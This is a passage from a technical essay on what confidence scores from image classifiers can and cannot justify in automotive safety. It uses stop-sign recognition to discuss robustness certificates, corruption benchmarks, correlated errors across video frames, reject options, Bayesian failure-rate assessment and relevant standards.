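With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.95, the radius is 0.41, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. A standard input has 150,528 pixel values, so this radius allows all of them to change by only about 0.001 each, or a quarter of one brightness level. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel could easily change a typical value by 0.05, a total distance of about 19, so the certificate wouldn't cover that shift, let alone a new viewpoint.

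The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one, and the certified label may be wrong. As Zhao points out, the certificate also doesn't measure probabilistic robustness, because the random copies are used to find a safe radius rather than to estimate how often natural changes alter the label.

Sampling adds a small chance that the certificate is wrong. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), existing methods usually keep that chance below 0.1%, but must run the network thousands to tens of thousands of times per image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a method that is nearly ten times as fast.

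*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) applies smoothing to the internal numbers that an image generator turns into a picture. A small change to these numbers can alter an object's shape or pose, so it resembles a new view of the object more than pixel noise does. The guarantee covers only pictures the generator can produce, and some of them may show a different scene.

Kalita and Singh offer a certificate that takes less computation and leaves the classifier unchanged. A label can change only if the logits move far enough to erase the top class's lead over the runner-up. They apply the six mild alterations to a set of calibration images, which need no labels, measure how far the logits move, and use conformal prediction to set a threshold. A new photograph gets a certificate if its lead exceeds the threshold.

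At a 5% error level, at most 5% of all photographs will both receive a certificate and change label under one of the six alterations. If only 10% of photographs receive a certificate, up to half of those could still change label. As with ordinary conformal prediction, a threshold calibrated on daytime photographs may fail on photographs taken at night.

### Fifteen corruptions with equal weights

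Corruption benchmarks test a classifier on a fixed list of altered pictures. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced the best known, ImageNet-C, which has 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion, each at five levels of severity. The paper defines corruption robustness as average performance when corruptions occur with their approximate real-world frequencies, but the usual score doesn't use these frequencies.

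*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the formula for each type:

corruption error = sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities / the same sum for AlexNet

AlexNet, an older network, is the reference. If a classifier's five error rates add up to 1.5 and AlexNet's add up to 3.0, the corruption error is the ratio of the two, 50%, which isn't the probability of any event. The final score is the plain average of the 15 ratios.

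Weighting conditions equally, rather than by how often they occur, can change which classifier has the lower average error. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 10% of rainy pictures and 40% of pictures with sensor noise, while classifier B is wrong on 20% of each. With equal weights, A has an average error of 25% and B has 20%. If rain is nine times as common as sensor noise and the weights reflect this, A's average falls to 13% and B's stays at 20%.

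Choosing which corruptions to include in a benchmark is a form of weighting. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) calls two corruptions overlapping when networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. A benchmark with several overlapping kinds of noise gives noise extra weight, even though each corruption counts equally. A good average can also hide one severe weakness, so *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026), a paper on forecasts from sensor data, reports the worst scenario separately.

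### Who can justify the weights?

Some parts of the distribution are easier to justify than others. A camera maker can measure sensor noise in a laboratory, and a carmaker can use driving records to estimate how often its cars are driven in rain or darkness (part of their operational profile). It is much harder to estimate how often a branch hides a particular part of a sign, or how often fog and glare occur together.

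If the carmaker knows only a range for each weight, it can apply the distribution-free approach to conditions instead of pixels. Take the four rates from the first table, and suppose driving records show that rainy nights make up at most 5% of encounters with the sign, dry nights at most 30% and rainy days at most 15%. The lowest possible average puts all three at their limits and leaves 50% for dry days:

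0.05 × 50% + 0.30 × 80% + 0.15 × 90% + 0.50 × 98% = 89%

With no limits on the weights, the lowest average is 50%, the rate on rainy nights. The records therefore make a large difference, and the carmaker can defend the 89% without knowing the exact weights. But the four rates are also averages, and the rate for dry nights could be much lower under one street lamp.

An average is the wrong quantity if someone is trying to cause an error. Suppose a sticker can land in 1,000 places on the sign and only one changes the label. If stickers land at random, the label stays the same 99.9% of the time, but a vandal who knows the harmful place will put the sticker there every time. Webb and colleagues say that their measure may not suit cases with an effective adversary, where the distance to the nearest failure can matter more than how common failures are.

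*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes probabilistic robustness as the probability that an attack fails, which is accurate only if the attacker picks one change at random. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can test many changes. If 2% of random changes cause an error, the chance of finding at least one in 100 tries is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. A deliberate search can do far better. The *PRBench* network that kept 97.6% of its correct labels under weak random noise classified no pictures correctly under the strongest attacks. The adversarially trained network still classified 46% correctly under the strongest attack.

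Attackers can also adapt to a stability check. Kalita and Singh found that their consistency score ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an unaltered one 83% of the time, compared with 37% for the softmax score. When the attacker also tried to keep the label stable, the attacks could evade the check, but far fewer of them changed the label.

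## When does taking another image reduce the risk of error?

A car approaching the junction photographs the stop sign many times, so later images might correct an error in the first one. How much they help depends on whether the classifier misreads every sign equally often or misreads a few signs almost every time. A calibrated score isn't enough to tell which is the case.

Suppose the classifier scores every photograph at 0.95 and labels 95% of them correctly. Let e be a scene's error rate, the fraction of its images that the classifier gets wrong. If n images of the scene come from independently chosen conditions, the chance that all n are wrong is eⁿ. For a scene picked at random, the chance is the average of eⁿ over all scenes:

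P(all n wrong) = mean of eⁿ ≥ (mean of e)ⁿ

Even if errors on different images of the same scene are independent, the chance that two or more images are all wrong equals the average error rate raised to the number of images only if every scene has the same error rate. For example, if half the scenes have an error rate of 0% and half have 10%, the average is 5%. Two images are then both wrong in 0.5% of cases, twice the 0.25% that squaring the average would give.

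The next table shows four ways an average error rate of 5% could be distributed across scenes. The middle rows use beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. The correlation is between errors on two images of the same scene. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the classifier always gets either both images right or both wrong.

| Error rates of the scenes | Correlation | Second image wrong if the first is | All five wrong | At least three of five wrong |
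|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every scene | 0 | 5% | 0.00003% | 0.12% |
| Beta distribution | 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.016% | 1.0% |
| Beta distribution | 0.5 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 100% for 5% of scenes, 0% for the rest | 1 | 100% | 5% | 5% |

The chance that the classifier gets all five images wrong ranges from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in 20, even though the score of 0.95 is calibrated in every row. This chance matters if the car stops whenever the classifier labels any image "stop sign", a rule that also causes more needless stops. For a majority vote, the relevant figures are in the last column. At a correlation of 0.5, voting over five images lowers the error rate only from 5% to 4.1%, and even unlimited images would lower it to about 3.7%.

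Agreement between the images is also weaker evidence that the label is correct when errors are correlated. If there are only two types of sign, five matching labels are wrong in 0.02% of cases at a correlation of 0.1 and in 1.2% at a correlation of 0.5. In the last row of the table, five matching labels are no more reliable than one.

### Errors within and between scenes

The correlation measures how much of the error lies between scenes. Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, and let p be the average error rate. The variance of the outcome then has two parts:

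p(1 − p) = variance of e between scenes + mean of e(1 − e) within scenes

The within-scene correlation is the between-scene variance divided by the total variance. With p = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.1, the total variance of 0.0475 splits into 0.00475 between scenes and 0.04275 within them. Taking more images of one scene averages out the within-scene variance but leaves the between-scene variance unchanged. For images with the same score, the between-scene variance is the grouping loss described earlier, with each scene as its own group.

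### Coincident failures

Reliability engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the failures of independently written versions are correlated. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure suggests a hard input, on which a second version is also more likely to fail. The probability that two versions both fail equals the probability expected under independence plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. In the calculation above, scenes correspond to inputs and images to versions.

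In one hypothetical example, a version fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. The voting system needs 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, but would need only 5 if the versions failed independently.

Extra votes can even make an error more likely. If the classifier gives 60% of a sign's images the same wrong label, a vote over five images is wrong 68% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as more images are added. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which seven software versions are best and adding more makes the system worse.

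*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) extends a similar model that Hughes developed for hardware in 1987. If one of two identical emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful, so the other pump is more likely to fail too. Littlewood notes that a program that fails on an input always fails on it, while a pump may fail today and start tomorrow in the same conditions. A deterministic classifier that misclassifies an image will likewise misclassify it every time, but it may correctly classify a new image of the same scene, just as the pump may start on another day.

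### A deliberately different second look

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offered a partial way out, which is to make the versions different on purpose. For two cameras A and B, with error rates e_A and e_B on the same scene, the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = mean of e_A × mean of e_B + covariance of e_A and e_B

The covariance is negative if each camera tends to do well where the other does badly. Suppose half the signs stand against a low sun and half stand in the dark. Camera A is wrong on 9% of the first group and 1% of the second, an average of 5%. A second camera of the same type has the same error rates, so both are wrong in 0.41% of cases. A night-vision camera with the opposite error rates also averages 5%, but pairing it with camera A lowers the joint error rate to 0.09%, below the 0.25% expected from independent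 errors.

An engineer can't count on a negative covariance. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) see no way to justify assuming one in a real application, and the one negative value they cite comes from a rather contrived experiment. They also warn that a very different second version may be so much less reliable that another version of the more reliable kind would be better.

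Their review describes the best-known test of whether versions of a program fail independently, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Groups of three that decided by majority were still about ten times as reliable as single versions on average, although some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

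Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured the correlation between image classifiers' errors. Two networks that saw the same pictures of handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71 when they shared training data and about 0.58 when they didn't. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. In another experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average error correlation was about 0.25.

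If each network were wrong 5% of the time, both would be wrong in 3.6% of cases at a correlation of 0.71 and in 1.4% at 0.25. The drop suggests that a new viewpoint helps more than a new network, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of viewpoint, because classifying the digits was a different task and the networks that did it were wrong about a quarter of the time.

A different kind of sensor removes some shared causes of error. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), assuming that sensors fail independently works reasonably well when sunlight blinds a camera but leaves a radar's distance measurements intact. The assumption can fail when the fault lies in the software or in the calibration between sensors, because each sensor may still appear healthy. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) concludes that using sensors that work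 on different principles can reduce the influence of common causes but not eliminate it. Radar is also of limited use for traffic signs because it may detect the metal plate but can't read the word "STOP".

### Why the next frame adds so little

The calculation for five images assumed that the conditions were chosen independently for each image. Consecutive video frames share most of their conditions as well as their scene. If c is the shared conditions, the chance that all n frames are wrong is the mean of e(scene, c)ⁿ, which is at least the mean of e(scene)ⁿ by the same inequality.

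Suppose a branch hides a sign from 20% of camera positions, and the classifier is wrong from exactly those positions. Five frames from nearly the same position are all wrong 20% of the time, while five images from independently chosen positions are all wrong only 0.03% of the time.

At 50 km/h, a car filming at 30 frames per second travels less than 2 metres over five frames. If the sign is 50 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side, the viewing angle changes by about 0.1 degrees over those frames. By the time the sign is 10 metres ahead, the angle has changed by 13 degrees and the sign looks almost five times as large. Whether the new view helps depends on what caused the error.

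| Cause of the error | Still there in the next frame? | Still there from much closer? | Still there for a second camera alongside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | No | No | No |
| Branch in front of the sign | Yes | Often not | Usually |
| Dirt on the lens | Yes | Usually | No |
| Sticker on the sign | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A frozen video feed is the extreme case, because every "new" frame is the same picture.

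Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, list low sun, strong gusts of rain and poorly reflecting objects as causes of error that often last a few seconds and so affect many measurements in a row. They point out that driver-assistance systems usually wait for several consistent measurements before they react. Errors therefore seldom matter unless several occur in a row.

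*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports simulations of a car following another vehicle. Once the car detected the vehicle about 75% of the time, detecting it more often did not further reduce collisions. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. An error rate per frame therefore isn't enough for a safety argument. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a separate formula to connect that error rate to the rate of dangerous sequences, and the formula can differ between conditions such as rain and clear weather.

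In Shankar and colleagues' test, accuracy fell from 84.8% on middle frames to 70.2% on whole scenes, which gives a rough idea of how strongly errors within a scene are correlated. If errors were independent, the classifier would have been right on all 20 or so frames in only about 4% of scenes. A beta distribution that matches both measured accuracies has a within-scene correlation of about 0.7. At that correlation, a classifier with an average error of 5% would get all five frames wrong 2.4% of the time. This estimate depends on the choice of a beta distribution and applies only to frames taken a fraction of a second apart.

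### Combining confidence over time

A system that uses several frames needs one label for the whole series and a confidence in that label. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested several ways of producing both. They used 1,307 series of about 30 photographs, each series taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They added simulated rain, darkness, dirt and other defects in realistic combinations, most of which stayed the same throughout a series. They tested the methods on runs of 10 frames from signs they hadn't used for training or calibration.

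The network was wrong on 7.89% of single frames. A majority vote over the frames seen so far was wrong 5.57% of the time on average, and 3.69% of the time by the tenth frame. Part of the improvement by the tenth frame came from the car getting closer, which also made single-frame errors rarer, so 5.57% is the fairer figure to compare with 7.89%. If errors had been independent at the same average rate, a ten-frame vote would have been wrong less than 0.06% of the time. Some of the dependence between errors came from the fixed simulated weather, but real weather also rarely changes during an approach.

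Groß and colleagues then compared five estimates of the chance that the voted label was wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the score that comes from underestimating the chance of error.

| Estimate for the voted label | Brier score | Overconfidence (hundred-thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest frame's estimate | 0.0498 | 3.9 |
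| Product of all frames' estimates | 0.0490 | 560 |
| Highest estimate so far | 0.0588 | 0.05 |
| Lowest estimate so far | 0.0481 | 18 |
| Time-series-aware wrapper | **0.0356** | **0** |

Multiplying the error estimates is correct only if errors are independent. Two frames with an 8% chance of error each would give 0.64%, and ten would give practically zero. This rule was by far the most overconfident, but its Brier score was slightly better than that of using only the latest frame, so an engineer who looked only at the Brier score could pick a dangerous rule.

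The wrapper is a decision tree outside the network that estimates the error rate from conditions such as rain. The time-series version also uses four facts about the frames so far:

- the share of frames that agree with the voted label
- the number of frames
- the number of different labels
- the total certainty of the frames that agree

The first and last of these were enough to reach the best Brier score. The wrapper gave its lowest estimate, a 0.72% chance of error, in 65.9% of cases. Groß and colleagues present this figure as an upper bound with 99.9% confidence.

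That confidence may be too high. Each group of cases in the tree needed at least 200 calibration frames, but 200 frames could come from only 20 runs, and the calculation may have treated them as independent. The method also relies on a tracker to recognise when a new sign appears, so that the votes for two signs don't mix.

### What data would reveal the correlation?

To estimate the correlation, an engineer needs several labelled images of each of many signs. If a sign has m images and the classifier gets k of them wrong, the chance that a random pair of its images are both wrong is

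k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1))

Averaging this over signs estimates the mean of e², and the correlation is (mean of e² − p²) / (p(1 − p)). Two images per sign are enough to calculate this.

The average error and the correlation are not enough to find the chance that the classifier gets all five images wrong. Suppose it always fails on 0.52% of signs and has an error rate of 4.5% on the others. The average error is 5% and the correlation is 0.1, as in the second row of the first table. But the classifier gets all five images wrong in about 0.52% of cases instead of 0.016%. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how versions fail together.

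The engineer therefore needs at least five images per sign, and enough signs to find the rare ones on which the classifier always fails. If none of about 3,000 randomly chosen signs gets five wrong answers, the 3/n rule from the previous section puts the rate of such signs below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The images should cover different days, distances and lighting, in proportions that match the car's operational profile. Short bursts of video would also show how quickly the correlation falls as the car moves. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that it is high within 1 metre of driving and mostly gone after 10 metres, but they call this ad hoc. Shankar and colleagues' two collections are usefully large, with 57,897 images in 3,139 sets. But each set holds nearly identical frames from less than a second of video, so the collections can't show what a new viewpoint adds.

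All photographs of a physical sign can share one correct label, which reduces the work of labelling. Doing without labels is riskier. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, tried to infer the reliability of sensors by comparing them with one another on driving data from Waymo, a robotaxi company. Their estimates could come close to the right values, but changed with the method's settings.

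Showing that errors are almost independent takes far more data. Suppose two cameras each fail once in 1,000 images, and a carmaker wants to claim that they fail together about once in a million. The correlation between their errors must be no more than about 0.001. According to Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing this takes several million labelled pairs of images, about as many as testing the combined system directly.

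## What safety claims can a confidence score support?

Suppose a carmaker installs the sign classifier in 1,000 cars, each of which passes 20 signs a day. If all 20,000 daily predictions scored 0.95, and the scores were calibrated on the signs these cars pass, about 1,000 predictions a day would be wrong. The carmaker can plan for that many errors, but it would need other measurements to claim that the classifier works in fog, that it will keep giving a sign the same label as the car gets closer, or that a vandal can't fool it.

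| What the engineer measures | A claim it supports | A claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration on a population that matches the fleet's | The expected number of errors across the fleet | The error rate in fog |
| Accuracy or calibration within a named condition | The error rate in fog | That this foggy sign has the right label |
| Frequencies of the scenes that could lie behind an image | The chance that these pixels show a stop sign | That the next photograph will get the same label |
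| Agreement between retrained networks | How much the label depends on the training run | That the label is right |
| Same-scene agreement | How stable the label is for the sign ahead, over stated conditions | That the stable label is right |
| A worst-case certificate | That no change within a stated limit alters the label | Resistance to a sticker that exceeds the limit |

The percentages in every row except the last apply to cases that arise by chance. An attacker chooses the case, so none of those percentages gives an upper limit on how often an attack succeeds.

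### When some errors cost more than others

Even the first claim, about errors across a fleet, can mislead a carmaker that cares more about harm than the number of errors. Höltgen works out when probabilities correctly predict the total loss from many decisions, using a broad definition of calibration. Probabilities are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur. For example, 200 error probabilities that add up to 10 are calibrated if the classifier mislabels 10 of the 200 images, whatever the individual probabilities are.

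Höltgen proves that if the predictions are calibrated on each set of cases with equal stakes, then

predicted total cost = actual total cost

The proof groups the cases by the loss each outcome would cause. Within a group, only the number of errors affects the total loss, and calibration on that group makes the predicted number of errors correct.

If the stakes are the same every time, ordinary calibration is enough to choose a threshold. In Höltgen's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 3. Carrying it is better when the probability of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are calibrated, this threshold gives the lowest actual total loss of any fixed threshold.

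By the same calculation, with the earlier losses of 1 for a needless stop and 100 for running a stop sign, the car should stop whenever the probability of a stop sign is above 1/101, or about 1%. The decision may therefore depend on whether a softmax value of 0.02 for "stop sign" is accurate when the classifier labels the image "give way", and top-label calibration doesn't test that value.

Ordinary calibration can fail when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the classifier gives 1,000 images a score of 0.95. An error does 1 unit of harm on each of the 900 images from quiet roads and 100 units on each of the 100 images from busy junctions.

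| | Errors on quiet roads | Errors at busy junctions | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the score | 45 | 5 | 50 | 545 |
| Actual, if errors gather at busy junctions | 30 | 20 | 50 | 2,030 |

The classifier makes exactly the predicted number of errors, but they do almost four times the predicted harm. To find the problem, the engineer would have to check calibration at busy junctions separately. Höltgen also shows that approximate calibration gives approximately correct totals, so small calibration gaps have a limited effect unless they occur where errors are very harmful.

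Even a correctly calculated total may be the wrong quantity to optimize. Someone who wants above all else to avoid the worst outcome would carry an umbrella whenever the probability of rain was above zero. A carmaker that took the same view of collisions would make its cars stop at every sign.

### Declining to answer

With a reject option, a car accepts a label only if the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise does something cautious, such as slowing down. Coverage is the share of labels the car accepts, though the word means something different in conformal prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted labels. The example below uses an invented test of 1,000 signs.

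| Lowest accepted score | Accepted | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 800 | 8 | 80% | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 27 | 90% | 3.0% |
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 100% | 7.0% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so poorly calibrated scores can still give an excellent one. At a threshold of 0.95, the system rejects 200 signs, including 138 that it would have read correctly. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the car does after rejecting a sign. A hospital can send a rejected scan to a radiologist, but when a car is 30 metres from a junction, there is little time for a person to check the sign.

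An engineer who tries many thresholds on a small test set may pick one that did well by luck. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) guards against this by fixing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size in advance. It computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate of each combination, strict enough that all 315 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The engineer then picks the threshold that accepts the most images among those whose bounds are below the target error rate.

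Testing so many rules has a price. If a rule accepts m calibration images without an error, its bound is

1 − (0.05/315)^(1/m)

A rule must therefore accept at least 171 images without an error to certify a 5% limit, and 871 to certify a 1% limit. Gogulapati tested the procedure on a CIFAR-10 classifier that was wrong on about 7% of images. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit, a threshold on softmax entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images, and 2.05% of those were misclassified. With 250 calibration images, a score based on how far the network's internal summary of an image lay from those of correctly classified images couldn't certify the limit. These results come from one network and one dataset.

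The certificate is a marginal guarantee that requires future images to come from the same population as the calibration images. Gogulapati claims nothing about distribution shift, but if only the mix of named conditions changes, an engineer can extend the certificate by certifying each condition separately, as with conformal prediction. With limits of 1% in clear weather and 4% in fog, the overall limit stays at 4% however often fog occurs.

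The engineer can instead assume a limit on how much more common any kind of accepted case may become. If none becomes more than three times as common, a certified 1% becomes 3%. Neither method covers a stop sign design that never appeared in the calibration population.

### Adding information from outside the network

The softmax score depends only on the pixels and the network. An uncertainty wrapper, the kind of program that Groß and colleagues extended to video, also uses information about the circumstances. The design follows a division of uncertainty into three sources, which *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty* (2018) describes:

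- Model fit covers the errors that a network makes even on good inputs, for example because it had too little training data.
- Input quality covers the extra errors caused by poor inputs, such as photographs taken in rain or darkness.
- Scope compliance concerns whether someone is using the network outside the conditions for which its makers trained and tested it.

Engineers can estimate the first by ordinary testing. For the second, a decision tree divides the intended uses into groups with similar error rates, such as driving on wet roads at night. For the third, a separate model estimates the chance that the current case is out of scope. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) gives the example of comparing a car's GPS position with the region where the sign recogniser is meant to be used. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023)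 applies the same design to numerical medical data.

Suppose the photograph at the junction falls into a group with an error rate of at most 3%, and the scope model gives a 2% chance that the car has left the approved region. A cautious way to combine the figures is to count every out-of-scope prediction as wrong:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.9%

Unlike a softmax score, the 3% estimate comes with a description of its reference population, so an engineer can look up which cases it contains. The estimate is still an average over those cases, and it can change abruptly at the decision tree's boundaries. If the tree separates light from heavy rain at 4 millimetres an hour, the estimate may jump between 3.9 and 4.1 even though the photographs look the same.

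The scope check is limited by what it measures. GPS can show that a car has crossed a border, but not that a road crew has put up an unfamiliar temporary sign. The 2% is also hard to test, because doing so requires data on how often cars meet situations that the engineers excluded.

### Failures per demand

A carmaker needs some evidence before any customer drives the car. Zhao distinguishes systems that control something continuously, for which engineers count failures per hour, from systems that respond to particular demands, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. The usual measure for a shutdown system is the probability of failure per demand.

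For the sign classifier, a sensible demand is one approach to one sign, not one frame, because errors in neighbouring frames are correlated. The probability of failure is then

sum over conditions of (share of approaches × probability of failure in that condition)

The shares make up the operational profile, and the result depends on them just as it did for the commuter and the night-shift driver.

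Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in a million approaches, the 3/n rule from earlier requires about 3 million approaches without a failure. A test fleet of 1,000 cars that each pass 20 signs a day would need 150 days. For one failure in a billion, the same fleet would need about 410 years. Retraining the network produces a different classifier, so the earlier test results no longer fully apply.

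Assessors can test less if they also use other evidence, such as the record of similar systems. Bayes' rule can combine this evidence with the test results, but it needs a prior, and few people could justify a complete one. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method finds the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

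In their main example, the assessor is 90% sure that a vehicle's safety monitor meets a development target of 1.09 failures in 10 billion classifications. The assessor wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than some less strict limit b. After n classifications without a failure, the confidence is at least

0.9G / (0.9G + 0.1B)

where G = (1 − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ is the chance of such a record if the monitor only just meets its target, and B = (1 − b)ⁿ is the chance if its failure rate is just above b.

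For a limit of one in a million, the assessor needs about 750,000 classifications instead of 3 million. Almost all of this reduction comes from the initial 90%. An assessor who began at 50% would need about 2.9 million, so anyone relying on the 750,000 figure has to justify the 90% with evidence from before the test.

### The type of failure matters

Salako and Muhammad's main concern is what an assessor can conclude after the monitor fails. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger (a false positive) or by missing a danger (a false negative), but a log may record only that it failed. The table shows how many further classifications without a failure would restore 95% confidence after a single failure that follows about 900 billion successes.

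| What the log records | What the assessor assumes | Further successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of unknown type | A minimum for the total failure rate or for each type | About 10 billion |
| The type of failure | Each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| The type of failure | Only the total failure rate has a minimum | No number is enough |

The last row follows from Bayes' rule. The assessor's stated beliefs are consistent with a prior under which a good monitor never produces a false positive. Under that prior, one logged false positive reduces the probability that the monitor is good to zero, and no later success can raise it. If the log records only "failure", the failure could have been a false negative, so confidence can recover.

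The less detailed log therefore makes the assessor more confident, even though the method always calculates the lowest confidence. Salako and Muhammad correct for this by repeating the calculation for every possible split between the two types and using the lowest result.

Few assessors would hold the prior behind the last row, and Salako and Muhammad call their reliability targets illustrative. The middle row is harder to dismiss, because raising the assumed minimum for each type a thousandfold would still leave a requirement of several trillion. A carmaker can avoid much of the problem by recording whether the car missed a stop sign or stopped for something else.

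Determining the right answer can take work too. If the monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, the braking might have prevented one or might have been needless. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually with a simulation. Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't include errors in that reconstruction.

Their calculations also apply to one "operational slice" at a time, such as dry urban roads by day, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10–15 metres per second, with one version of the software. Within a slice, the basic method assumes that outcomes are independent. If the assessor has some doubt about this, a growing record of successes at first raises the guaranteed confidence but eventually lowers it towards zero, because a very long run of successes might mean only that conditions stayed easy.

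### From the classifier to the car

Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and the people who supervise it. Suppose the classifier misses the stop sign in 1 of every 1,000 approaches, the car's map fails to correct 1 in 10 of those errors, and another vehicle is crossing 1 time in 50. If these events are independent, the car drives into the path of another vehicle in 2 of every million approaches.

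If half of the missed signs are temporary ones at roadworks, which the map never includes, the map fails to correct 55% of the errors instead of 10%. The rate then rises to 11 in a million, even if the classifier's error rate and calibration stay the same.

A correct label can also lead to a dangerous action. If the car correctly labels a stop sign on a side street but assigns it to its own lane, it may brake suddenly in front of a lorry. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their bounds on classification errors can't yet be converted into rates of harm, because the conversion requires knowing how often dangerous situations arise and how severe they are. Zhao says that how to do this rigorously is an open research question.

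### Standards and guidance

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the main international standard for hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a classifier misreading a sign in low sun. ISO 26262 covers hazards from broken components. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 still applies, since the Serbian standards institute's catalogue listed the second edition as a working draft in July 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. Salako and Muhammad describe it as guidance on building convincing safety claims for such components.

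EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA planned to follow it in 2026 with a second proposal for particular areas of aviation. EASA's *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean, includes validating uncertainty estimates in its safety assessment of neural networks.

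The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on medical AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in the text marks a recommendation.

| Document | On uncertainty | On the reference population |
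|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Its main headings include acceptance criteria for the remaining risk and the evaluation of known and unknown hazardous scenarios | Its scope and main headings concern scenarios and don't mention a population for confidence scores |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Salako and Muhammad's summary mentions safety claims but no rule for confidence scores | The summary mentions no such requirement |
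| EASA's proposal and report | The report covers uncertainty estimates and inputs unlike the training data | EASA's approach relies on a defined operational design domain, the conditions in which the AI component should work |
| FDA draft | Recommends information on the uncertainty of outputs, any calibration and the statistical confidence of predictions | Recommends describing the intended patients and testing relevant subgroups, but doesn't require a population for each confidence score |

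An operational design domain is close to a reference population, but a list of permitted conditions doesn't define a reference population unless it also gives how often each condition occurs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) says that developers have had no further guidance on how to define these domains, and proposes a method.

The FDA draft comes closest to separating the different meanings of confidence. It warns that good overall results can hide poor results in a subgroup. It also describes studies that measure the same patient repeatedly, either with the same operator and device (repeatability) or with different ones (reproducibility). Both correspond to same-scene agreement, with a patient in place of the sign. The draft notes that such studies aren't always feasible, for instance when each measurement would expose the patient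 to more radiation.

### A specification for the sign classifier

A carmaker could replace "stop sign, 0.95" with a specification like the one below. The limits are invented, and a real team would derive them from the risk it accepts for the whole vehicle.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Distinguish stop signs from other signs in one named country, at up to 50 km/h, with software version 5.2 |
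| Demand | One approach to one sign, which ends in an accepted label or a rejection |
| Reference population | All such approaches by customers' cars in a year, with the shares of dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights taken from driving records |
| Missed stop signs | In each of the four conditions, the car accepts a wrong label for fewer than 1 in 1,000 stop signs |
| Needless stops | In each condition, the car accepts "stop sign" for fewer than 1 in 100 other signs |
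| Statistical confidence | 95% that all eight limits hold together |
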